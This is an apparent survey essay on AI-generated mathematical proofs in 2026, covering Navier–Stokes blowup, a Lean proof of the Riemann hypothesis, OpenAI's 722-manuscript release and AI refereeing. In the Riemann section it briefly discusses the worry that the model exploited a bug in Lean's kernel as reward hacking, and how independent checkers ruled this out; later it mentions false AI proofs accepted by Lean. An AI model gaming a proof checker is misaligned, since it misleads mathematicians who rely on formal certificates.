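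About 12 hours later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, also with a smooth force. According to the company's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026) in a post with the same title, OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Copies of the model, working as agents that exchanged messages, had a proof after 88 hours. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the effort used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

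The written proof is 166 pages, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the 616,000-line formal version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize it. The estimate multiplies an old rule of thumb, 40 hours per textbook page, by 20 because research papers are denser. That factor is a guess and probably too high. The same calculation gives about 100 working years for the 250 pages of the Kepler proof, but Flyspeck, which formalized that proof and its computer code, took about 20. Even a fifth of the estimate would still be about 13 years of work for one person.

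OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize, but only by using an outside force, which *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) calls a controversial loophole. Nobody could find this problem of statement fidelity by reading the Lean file, because the formal theorem can match the official wording perfectly and still leave open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Within a week of the proof's announcement, 25 Fields medalists had published a declaration, and the Clay Institute had said it was considering an announcement that the problem had "apparently been settled".

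### Blowup without a force

On 20 November, with a lot of help from AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, for the unforced Euler equations. A force of zero is smooth, so an unforced blowup answers either version of the question. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, therefore describes the Navier–Stokes result as stronger than OpenAI's.

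In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks that day's announcements by how well digested they were. He puts the Euler proof first because it has both a human-readable paper and a Lean proof. He calls the Navier–Stokes paper "technically human-readable" and its strategy broadly clear, but thinks someone still has to turn it into a professionally written proof.

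Experts had expected that strategy, among others, to work. The first step is to compute an approximate flow that keeps repeating itself at smaller and smaller scales. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a pattern that shrinks to half its size moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time to repeat. If the first repetition takes one second, the speed doubles infinitely many times within 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. The second step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to the computed one.

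In another Mastodon post in September, Tao (2026) had called this the more mainstream approach. A separate group had just used a neural network to find a promising candidate for the Euler equations but had not carried out the second step, which Tao thought might take enormous effort. Ten weeks later, Alpöge and Buckmaster had completed both steps for Navier–Stokes.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the August attempt

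For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Leonhard Euler showed that it is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p, so it contains information about all the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line.

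The positions of the zeros determine how irregular the primes are. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, is too high by 38,263. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million, and in general it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. During the attempt, the model proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

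The paper on this partial result runs just over 30 pages, names Claude (2026) as its author, and includes an appendix on how the model found the result. According to a note on the first page, the model produced and verified the argument, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and take responsibility for communicating it. By September, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri had posted a new proof that more than two-thirds of the zeros are on the line. OpenAI's October release went further in another direction, with a proof that rules out zeros in a strip. Human experts had worked through that proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

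### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). He wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33, ...

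The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take about 50 years.

On the day, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to check the Lean theorem's statement. That check was far easier than the one for the Connes result in August, because Mathlib already had a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

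The definition is the statement that every complex zero of the zeta function, other than the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Specialists in number theory and in Lean had vetted this definition without having to read any of Alpöge's files.

A more serious worry was that the AI might have exploited a bug in Lean's kernel to get such a huge proof accepted, a form of reward hacking. For *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) exported the proof as raw data, so that code hidden in the files could not interfere with the checking, and ran it through programs independent of Lean's kernel. One of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older version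 of con-leche had declined the file because it could not handle one kind of definition in it.

A formal proof shows that the con-leche checker cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory, which removes most of the worry about bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, and that two tools had confirmed that the theorem's statement was exactly Mathlib's. The communities declared full confidence in the proof one day after its release, whereas the Kepler referees had stopped after four years, 99% certain.

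People understood much less than they had verified. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of two large modern theories, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

A rough outline of the proof has since emerged. The proof builds large families of number-theoretic objects and puts upper and lower limits on their size. The lower limit is an elaborate version of the fact that a nonzero whole number is at least 1 in size. The largest terms in the two limits cancel, leaving a bound on the error in counting primes. The proof repeats one step of the construction many times. The gain grows in proportion to the number of repetitions and the loss grows with its square, and the best compromise gives an error of about square-root size.

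Rubinstein (2026) is writing a guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, for readers who know classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. He posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 pages a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. So a reader can see how the last part of the argument works but must rely on the Lean files for the rest.

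On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million, and passed the same kinds of checks. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines, about half as many as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Most of the original lines were evidently unnecessary, so the length of a first AI proof is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. Even the compact edition is code, and someone still has to explain the mathematics in it.

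| Result (2026) | Produced by | Written account | Lean proof | What people could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster with several AI models | Rough paper | Yes | The main ideas, explained by phone |
| Forced Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | 166 pages | 616,000 lines | No known full reading when Gamburd wrote |
| Unforced Euler, November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu with AI | Readable paper | Yes | A proof written for people to read |
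| Unforced Navier–Stokes, November | Alpöge and Buckmaster with AI | Paper that needs rewriting | Yes | The general strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge with an internal Claude model | None at release | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | A rough plan |

### Can a solution spoil a problem?

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao argued that an AI solution could harm research on the Navier–Stokes problem more than it helped. The answer has little direct use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their simulations work. Mathematicians value the problem mainly for the ideas that people develop while trying to solve it. Tao had hoped that AI would help solve it in a way that prepared the next round of progress. He now feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would "contaminate" the problem, so that it no longer led to anything else.

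After the announcement, Tao added an argument about secrecy. Nobody outside the companies knows which problems AI can solve, partly because the companies rarely report their failures, so a promising problem has become a scarce resource. If even a rumour of progress can set off a massive AI effort, researchers have good reason to keep their best research directions to themselves. Mathematicians have shared such ideas openly for centuries, and Tao thinks losing this habit would do the field lasting damage.

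The November proofs are fairly good evidence against at least the strongest form of the first argument. Buckmaster and his colleagues kept working on fluids after OpenAI's solution, and within ten weeks they had a stronger theorem and, for Euler, a readable paper. However, OpenAI had solved only the forced version, so specialists could still be first to answer the question that most interested them. The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test because the full question is now settled.

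Many people have started to work through the Riemann proof anyway, though this may not last, and few problems attract such attention. Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest, but notes that it at least has a human author whom others can ask. That author, Alpöge, may not be able to answer everything. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and his own attempt at an exposition was the 250,000-page draft.

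Tao's ranking does not establish that proofs are easier to digest when people take a larger part in finding them, because these cases cannot separate the effect of human involvement from the difficulty of the problem. Three people worked on the Euler proof, two on Navier–Stokes and one on the Riemann hypothesis, but the Riemann proof was also by far the longest and drew on the most theory, and Alpöge worked on all three.

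The mathematician Nestor Guillen takes a more hopeful view in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026). He agrees that mathematics is valuable for the understanding people gain, but thinks mathematicians should take communal pride when a language model produces a good idea. He sees these models as a way to draw on what other people have worked out, rather than as independent minds. The work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa fits this view well, since their method led to a breakthrough that AI helped complete. But Guillen's view doesn't remove Tao's worry, because people still have to develop ideas like theirs and need a reason to publish them early.

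The evidence for Tao's point about rumours is stronger. OpenAI says it started its Navier–Stokes effort because of rumours, and Alpöge and Buckmaster then published before their papers were ready. But Buckmaster said publicly in September that unfinished work suggested a path to unforced Euler, and he and his co-authors still announced the proof themselves. However, one of his co-authors works at Anthropic and had access to its internal models, an advantage few researchers have. Mathematicians also kept work secret before AI, as Andrew Wiles did for seven years with Fermat's Last Theorem.

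### The credit dispute

Buckmaster had kept his drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When he learned that OpenAI had a proof that also used an outside force, an approach hardly anyone else had been pursuing, he asked whether the company's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. In the statement Willison quotes, he says OpenAI did not answer the question about training but told him the model did not look up user data. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data.

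Nobody outside the company can settle this, because only OpenAI has the training data and the agents' logs. As with the August results, the Lean proof does not record where its ideas came from. First Proof published the logs from its second batch, but it had run publicly available models itself. According to Axios, the dispute is about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who is unsure has another reason to keep work secret, from the software as well as from colleagues.

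### Reasons to read a certified proof

For many purposes a formal certificate is enough. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is always correct if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. That condition has now been proved, so anyone can rely on the test without understanding Alpöge's proof, though they do have to read the theorem's statement. Emil Artin's conjecture on primitive roots also follows from a "generalized Riemann hypothesis", but one about a wider class of functions. Sutherland's page warns that the new theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions, so Artin's conjecture does not follow from it.

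In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked whether AI might "solve" mathematics as it is said to have solved chess. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable and give people insight, so a certificate alone does not count. They point out that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, yet the community learns from them. This reasonably describes what mathematicians want from a proof. But "empty" is too strong, because other theorems already follow from the result, and the Lean and Mathlib communities never said that the certificate replaced an explanation. In their statement, the communities look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

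Gamburd accepts that certificates are worthwhile, but wants people to understand the proofs as well. He cites Henri Poincaré's remark that knowing a route has no obstacles is different from knowing the reasons for taking it. In September he predicted proofs so long and tangled that nobody could understand them in a lifetime. He blamed the way companies train their models, which rewards proofs for passing the checker but not for being readable. The Riemann proof seemed to confirm his prediction ten weeks later. But Anthropic's team cut it to 76,000 lines within five days, so at least some of the tangle came from the way the model wrote the proof rather than from the mathematics.

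By the time of Gamburd's essay, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A full reading could show how much of the method comes from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which matters for credit, and whether the agents added anything that works for other equations. It would add little to anyone's confidence in the theorem, and the November proofs have superseded the result. In an August essay, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued that AI had so far recombined known ideas and had not developed a substantial new theory. Nobody can say whether the autumn proofs changed that until specialists have studied them.

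At the speed Thurston expected of specialists reading in their own field, the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof would take only a few days to a month to read. Specialists who have just a month might learn more from the unforced Euler paper, which its authors wrote for people to read.

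## The 722 manuscripts released in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, between the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis breakthroughs, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. Proofs about Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis attract readers because every mathematician knows the question, but most of the 372 problems matter mainly to specialists. More than three dozen mathematicians described the release in words like "overwhelming" and "surreal", according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge.

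### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the results came from an internal model that the public could not use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company sorted the manuscripts into 372 result families, each concerning a single problem. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of these problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems OpenAI posed.

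*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 103 of the families. One proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly 1 apart always have different colours. Another gives a faster way to multiply very large numbers. The mathematician Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory results and found almost all the major open problems in the field among them. Wu had expected this to happen about a year later.

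*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier had cost OpenAI millions.

Signal Desk reports that OpenAI said it had formalized the main results of 300 manuscripts. That is 42% of the 719 left after three early withdrawals. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, put the number of machine-checked papers at 162, which is 44% of 372, so they may have counted families rather than individual manuscripts. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized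 results could have issues".

Only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. The group theorist Henry Wilton complains, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that OpenAI did not share its failure rates or explain how it chose the problems. He is not quite right about the failure rates. OpenAI left them out in August, but this time it gave the number of problems it tried. His other complaint matters more, because a success rate of 9% means little unless readers know whether OpenAI picked problems it expected the model to solve.

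### A strip without zeros

The most celebrated result concerns the zeta function's nontrivial zeros, which all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrow with height. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the strip's centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof therefore rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

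The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions. It rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that number theorists had to allow for as possible exceptions in many theorems.

It follows that the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8). For x equal to a trillion, this is about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes itself, so the bound is useless there. But for x = 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, it is less than a ten-billionth of the number of primes. Nobody had proved a bound of this form with any power below 1.

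Tim Santens, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". In a remark that opens The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich said that a human who proved it would get an instant Fields Medal. The ideas seem less radical than the result. The proof uses a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers left after a series of exclusions, and the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

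Nobody has much reason to doubt this theorem. Someone outside OpenAI has rechecked its formal certificate, and the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Human experts also worked through the proof. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

The theorem was the strongest known result on the zeros for 45 days, until Alpöge announced the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) responded to the announcement the same day. People may still want to read the 199 pages for the sieve, but they no longer need them to locate the zeros.

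### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method that can tell, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

Nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000 for y² = x³ − 2. The obvious way to prove that no algorithm can is to find extra equations that have a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. Adding them to a problem would force its unknowns to be whole numbers. An algorithm for fractions could then also decide whether any equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody has found such equations, but OpenAI's model proved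 in 62 pages, without them, that no algorithm exists for fractions.

The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity, a link between equations and highly symmetric functions. No one had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. Checking all 62 pages would therefore show only that the theorem holds if the other two manuscripts are right.

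### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, bringing the number withdrawn or repaired to 17, or 2.4% of the release.

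The 2.4% rate is a minimum, because hardly anyone had read the October manuscripts after four days. It is low compared with Google's sweep of Erdős problems, where people graded every answer that passed the software's own filter and found most of them fundamentally flawed. The 2.4% also includes repairs as well as withdrawals, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

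OpenAI recorded the manuscripts it withdrew in a public log in the repository, although DeMillo and Lipton say it withdrew them "quietly". Anyone relying on a manuscript can check the log for corrections, but someone who downloaded a paper on the first day would have to know to look.

### Papers that rest on other papers

If a proof relies on ten earlier results, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Based on the first corrections, 98% is roughly what the rate would be if there were no more errors to find. The chance that all the results are sound falls quickly if the proof relies on more of them or on less reliable ones.

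| Inputs | Each 98% likely to be sound | Each 95% | Each 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 81% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% | 0.5% |

The Hilbert result depends on its own argument and two others being right. If each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all three are is 94%. At 90% each, it is 73%. If one argument failed, the theorem might still be true, and someone might repair the proof, as Hales and his colleagues did for the Kepler conjecture.

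Independence is a strong assumption, as the sign error showed, because papers that share a source tend to fail together. If ten results rest on one lemma, and only the lemma could be wrong, the chance that all ten are sound stays at 98%, but an error in the lemma would invalidate all ten.

Formal certificates change these figures a lot. If four of the ten inputs have certificates, about the same share as in the October release, we can treat those four as certain, and the chance rises to 0.98⁶, or 89%.

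A certificate for the final theorem helps much more, because the kernel accepts it only if every step it depends on has been proved. Readers then don't need to multiply probabilities and have only one statement to check against its intended meaning. If an intermediate lemma differs slightly from what its name suggests, either it is still enough for the next step or Lean rejects the proof.

This works only if the formal proof includes the earlier results. Someone could formalize the 62 pages on Hilbert's problem and take the other two theorems as hypotheses. The certificate would be valid, but those two theorems would be as uncertain as before. The hypotheses would at least be visible in the statement, whereas a reader of a prose paper can easily overlook a citation.

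### How long would it take to check everything?

New results arrive at a rate equal to the computing budget divided by the cost per result, and experts check them at a rate equal to the hours they can spare divided by the hours per check.

If 100 experts each gave 50 hours a year and checking a family took 40 hours, they could check 125 families a year and would need about three years for all 372. The 40-hour figure is an assumption, but it fits what Wilton expects. He names three problems on the list that he cares about, says there are at least ten more, and thinks going through the proofs will take months. At 40 hours each, thirteen checks would take 520 hours, or three months of full-time work.

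| What changes | Families checked a year | Time for all 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 | 3.0 years |
| 1,000 experts instead of 100 | 1,250 | 3.6 months |
| 200 hours per check, for long papers | 25 | 15 years |
| Three experts read each family | 42 | 9 years |
| 42% of families have certificates and take 4 hours each | 201 | 1.9 years |
| All families have certificates and take 4 hours each | 1,250 | 3.6 months |

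Certifying everything would speed up checking as much as finding 900 more experts. The four hours are for reading a formal statement and its definitions, which is probably too long for the nine lines about the zeta function and too short for a statement like the one on Connes's conjecture. They don't include time to understand the proof. If everything were certified, mathematicians could know within months that all the theorems were true but still need years to understand why.

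The totals also assume that any expert can read any paper. If a field has thirty families and ten qualified readers, the wait under the original assumptions is 2.4 years. With three readers, it is eight years, however many experts other fields have.

The cost of a published result includes the failed attempts, and OpenAI tried almost 11 problems for every family it published. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the computing cost per published result is about $1,100 to $11,000. At that price, a company could produce 125 results a year, enough to keep all 100 experts busy, for between $130,000 and $1.3 million. If it released another 372 families every year, 1,235 would be unread after five years, and the experts would need almost ten years to read them.

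This pace might not last, because people have to pose good problems before a model can solve them. Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. However, the October model left more than 3,600 problems for later models to try.

Some new results make older ones less urgent. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, within a day of each other (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture is that the amount of arithmetic needed to compute the permanent of an n by n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. One of the October families had proved a weaker bound, that a determinant that expresses the permanent must have size at least about n³. The November theorem implies that this size must grow faster than any fixed power of n, at least in almost all number systems,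 so people who only want the best bound can skip the October proof.

### The charge of pollution

DeMillo and Lipton, who argued with a co-author in 1979 that proofs become reliable through a social process, call the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They argue that machines can now produce proofs for almost nothing, while people take as long as ever to read them, and that the release would turn mathematicians into "unpaid, subservient content moderators" for a company. But they say mathematicians have no obligation to read any of it. If so, it is not obvious how files in a repository could do much harm.

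The charge makes most sense for people who were already working on one of the 372 problems. They can hardly ignore a manuscript that may have solved it, so they have to find out whether it is right before they spend another year on the problem. They never agreed to do this work. A formal certificate greatly reduces it, so the charge applies mainly to the 419 manuscripts that lacked one.

The Association for Human Mathematics also condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those identities. Aaronson says that open problems are there for anyone to solve, even a hated corporation, and that nobody has explained how holding back would benefit the public. This is a good answer to people who want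 companies to leave the problems alone, but DeMillo and Lipton instead want a company that claims a result to persuade mathematicians that it deserves their attention.

Like Kallel and El Louadi, DeMillo and Lipton stress that someone has to check the definitions in a formal proof. They give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had not ruled out such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded them.

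This is a serious problem for results about new or unsettled concepts, but much less so for the zeta function, whose definition people have used for over 150 years. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems because the definitions in those theorems keep changing. The theorem about the strip had already passed a formal prover when they made that prediction.

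They also list the model's reasoning and its translation into Lean first among the things a reader of a Lean proof must trust. But readers don't need to trust either, because Lean's kernel checks the code however the model arrived at it.

Their claims about bugs in Lean's kernel are better supported. They report that Lean accepted several false AI-written proofs over the summer, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that the independent checker nanoda also missed the errors. They fear that one false theorem in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless, since anything follows from a contradiction.

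However, after someone fixes a bug, anyone can recheck every certificate with the corrected checker. If each certificate took 11 minutes, as the large fluid-equation proof does in Lean's kernel, 300 would take 55 hours of processor time. When someone finds a mistake in a prose paper, by contrast, people have to track down and reread everything that relied on it.

DeMillo and Lipton's strongest argument is that a proof nobody can read is of little use even if it is correct. A Lean check gives one bit of information, verified or not, which they consider paltry. They say a manuscript's utility is effectively zero if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

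Knowing only whether a statement is true can still be very useful. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal certificate. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. People who design algorithms can use that without reading the proof, because they know which improvements to stop looking for. The release also answers a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most people expected.

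Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. On the night of the release, she told him that the paper was "so horribly written that it’s impossible to read it without AI help". She found that the citations were often irrelevant. The paper also named a lot of earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out using it. DeMillo and Lipton make a similar complaint.

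But Moshkovitz also learned a good deal from the paper that night. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state the main properties of a central device in the proof, and it assembled them from passages throughout the manuscript. She worked out that the proof depends on a strange new code with a recursive construction, which gave her an idea to study and a question to pursue. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

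Roman Sauer, also in the Proofs and Prompts collection, recognized one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run behaviour in moving systems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". He and Moshkovitz are both experts who had spent years on closely related questions, so their experience is weak evidence of what a graduate student would get from the same papers.

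As a test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that OpenAI pick one theorem and send someone to explain it, defend the definitions and take questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. Tao had suggested nearly the same standard for publishing a result. But preparing 372 such talks would take a great deal of expert time, which the test does not provide. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results, which could help with those results.

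### What gets read

Mathematicians began by choosing what to read. The guide on Fortnow's site groups 188 manuscripts by subject and marks the families that have a Lean proof. Two days after the release, the number theorist Frank Calegari posted a short digest of some of the results. He wrote that nobody had imagined proving an intermediate result as strong as the strip theorem without also getting the Riemann hypothesis. A reader can learn from that sentence why the 199-page paper matters. By the end of October, someone had written a follow-up paper to the theorem.

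Reading selectively makes the backlog much more manageable. Leech and colleagues say the release includes apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. Our 100 experts could check those 90 in about nine months. DeMillo and Lipton expect that mathematicians won't be able to separate signal from noise fast enough, but the early digests suggest that specialists can at least find the results they care about quickly.

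The day after the release, Aaronson thought that almost no human had understood any of the proofs. Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that he keeps telling students the goal is understanding, rather than being first to prove something "by button pressing". Nobody has counted how many of the 372 families at least one reader could explain to others.

Selective reading works worst for manuscripts that have no certificate and interest few people. These manuscripts can sit in the repository for years without anyone confirming or refuting them. Anyone who later needs one of their theorems will have to check it or accept the risk that it is wrong. An AI system that searches the literature could also cite the theorem in a new paper, and others could then build on that paper without knowing that nobody had read the original manuscript.

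## AI systems as referees

An AI reviewer can check a manuscript whether or not anyone finds it interesting, so it could review the papers that specialists never open. The number of papers is growing quickly. arXiv, the server where mathematicians and other scientists post preprints, received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022. Submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were another 30% higher, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a group of open language models.

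### False theorems on arXiv

In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, summarizes a study he worked on with four colleagues in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for false theorems in arXiv papers. The model picked out each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

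| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge: the wording fails but the intent is clear | 183 (27.90%) | 30 (21.90%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |

The rate of major errors fell by three-quarters, but the later rate is based on only two papers with major errors out of 137. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 would have had major errors on average, and a sample this size would have two or fewer about 1% of the time. So the rate probably fell, though a true later rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% would fit the data. The rise in the share of papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is more certain because it is based on many more papers.

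These labels depend on the model's judgment, so false alarms would make the rates too high and missed counterexamples would make them too low. The method also tests only for false statements, so a paper can pass with a serious gap in its proof of a true theorem.

Gehrunger thinks the fall is most likely because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they do this. He also suggests that newer papers are partly AI-written and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. If he is right about the authors' checks, the literature has improved, but if the second explanation is the main one, the errors are still there and have become harder to detect.

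The two groups of papers may also differ in subject or type of author. Some mistakes in the older papers may have become known before the model was trained, which would make them easier to find. Specialists could test these explanations by reading a sample of the 83 clean papers, or by comparing papers that acknowledge AI use with papers whose authors say they used none.

### Rejecting bad proofs without losing good ones

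A referee can reject a valid proof (a false rejection) or accept an invalid one (a false acceptance). Either mistake is easy to avoid alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) cap false rejections, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare, and then try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible.

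The program OSVerify separates finding an error from confirming it. A language model first splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each part in two again. It searches for errors in the whole proof and in every part, always with the full text available. It then explains why each suspected error might invalidate the proof.

This search produces many false alarms, so a second stage, the validator, examines one suspected error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify collects 16 verdicts on each suspected error and rejects the proof if enough of them on any single error are "substantial". This threshold controls the rate of false rejections.

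The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. On solutions to First Proof's research questions, one model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1.

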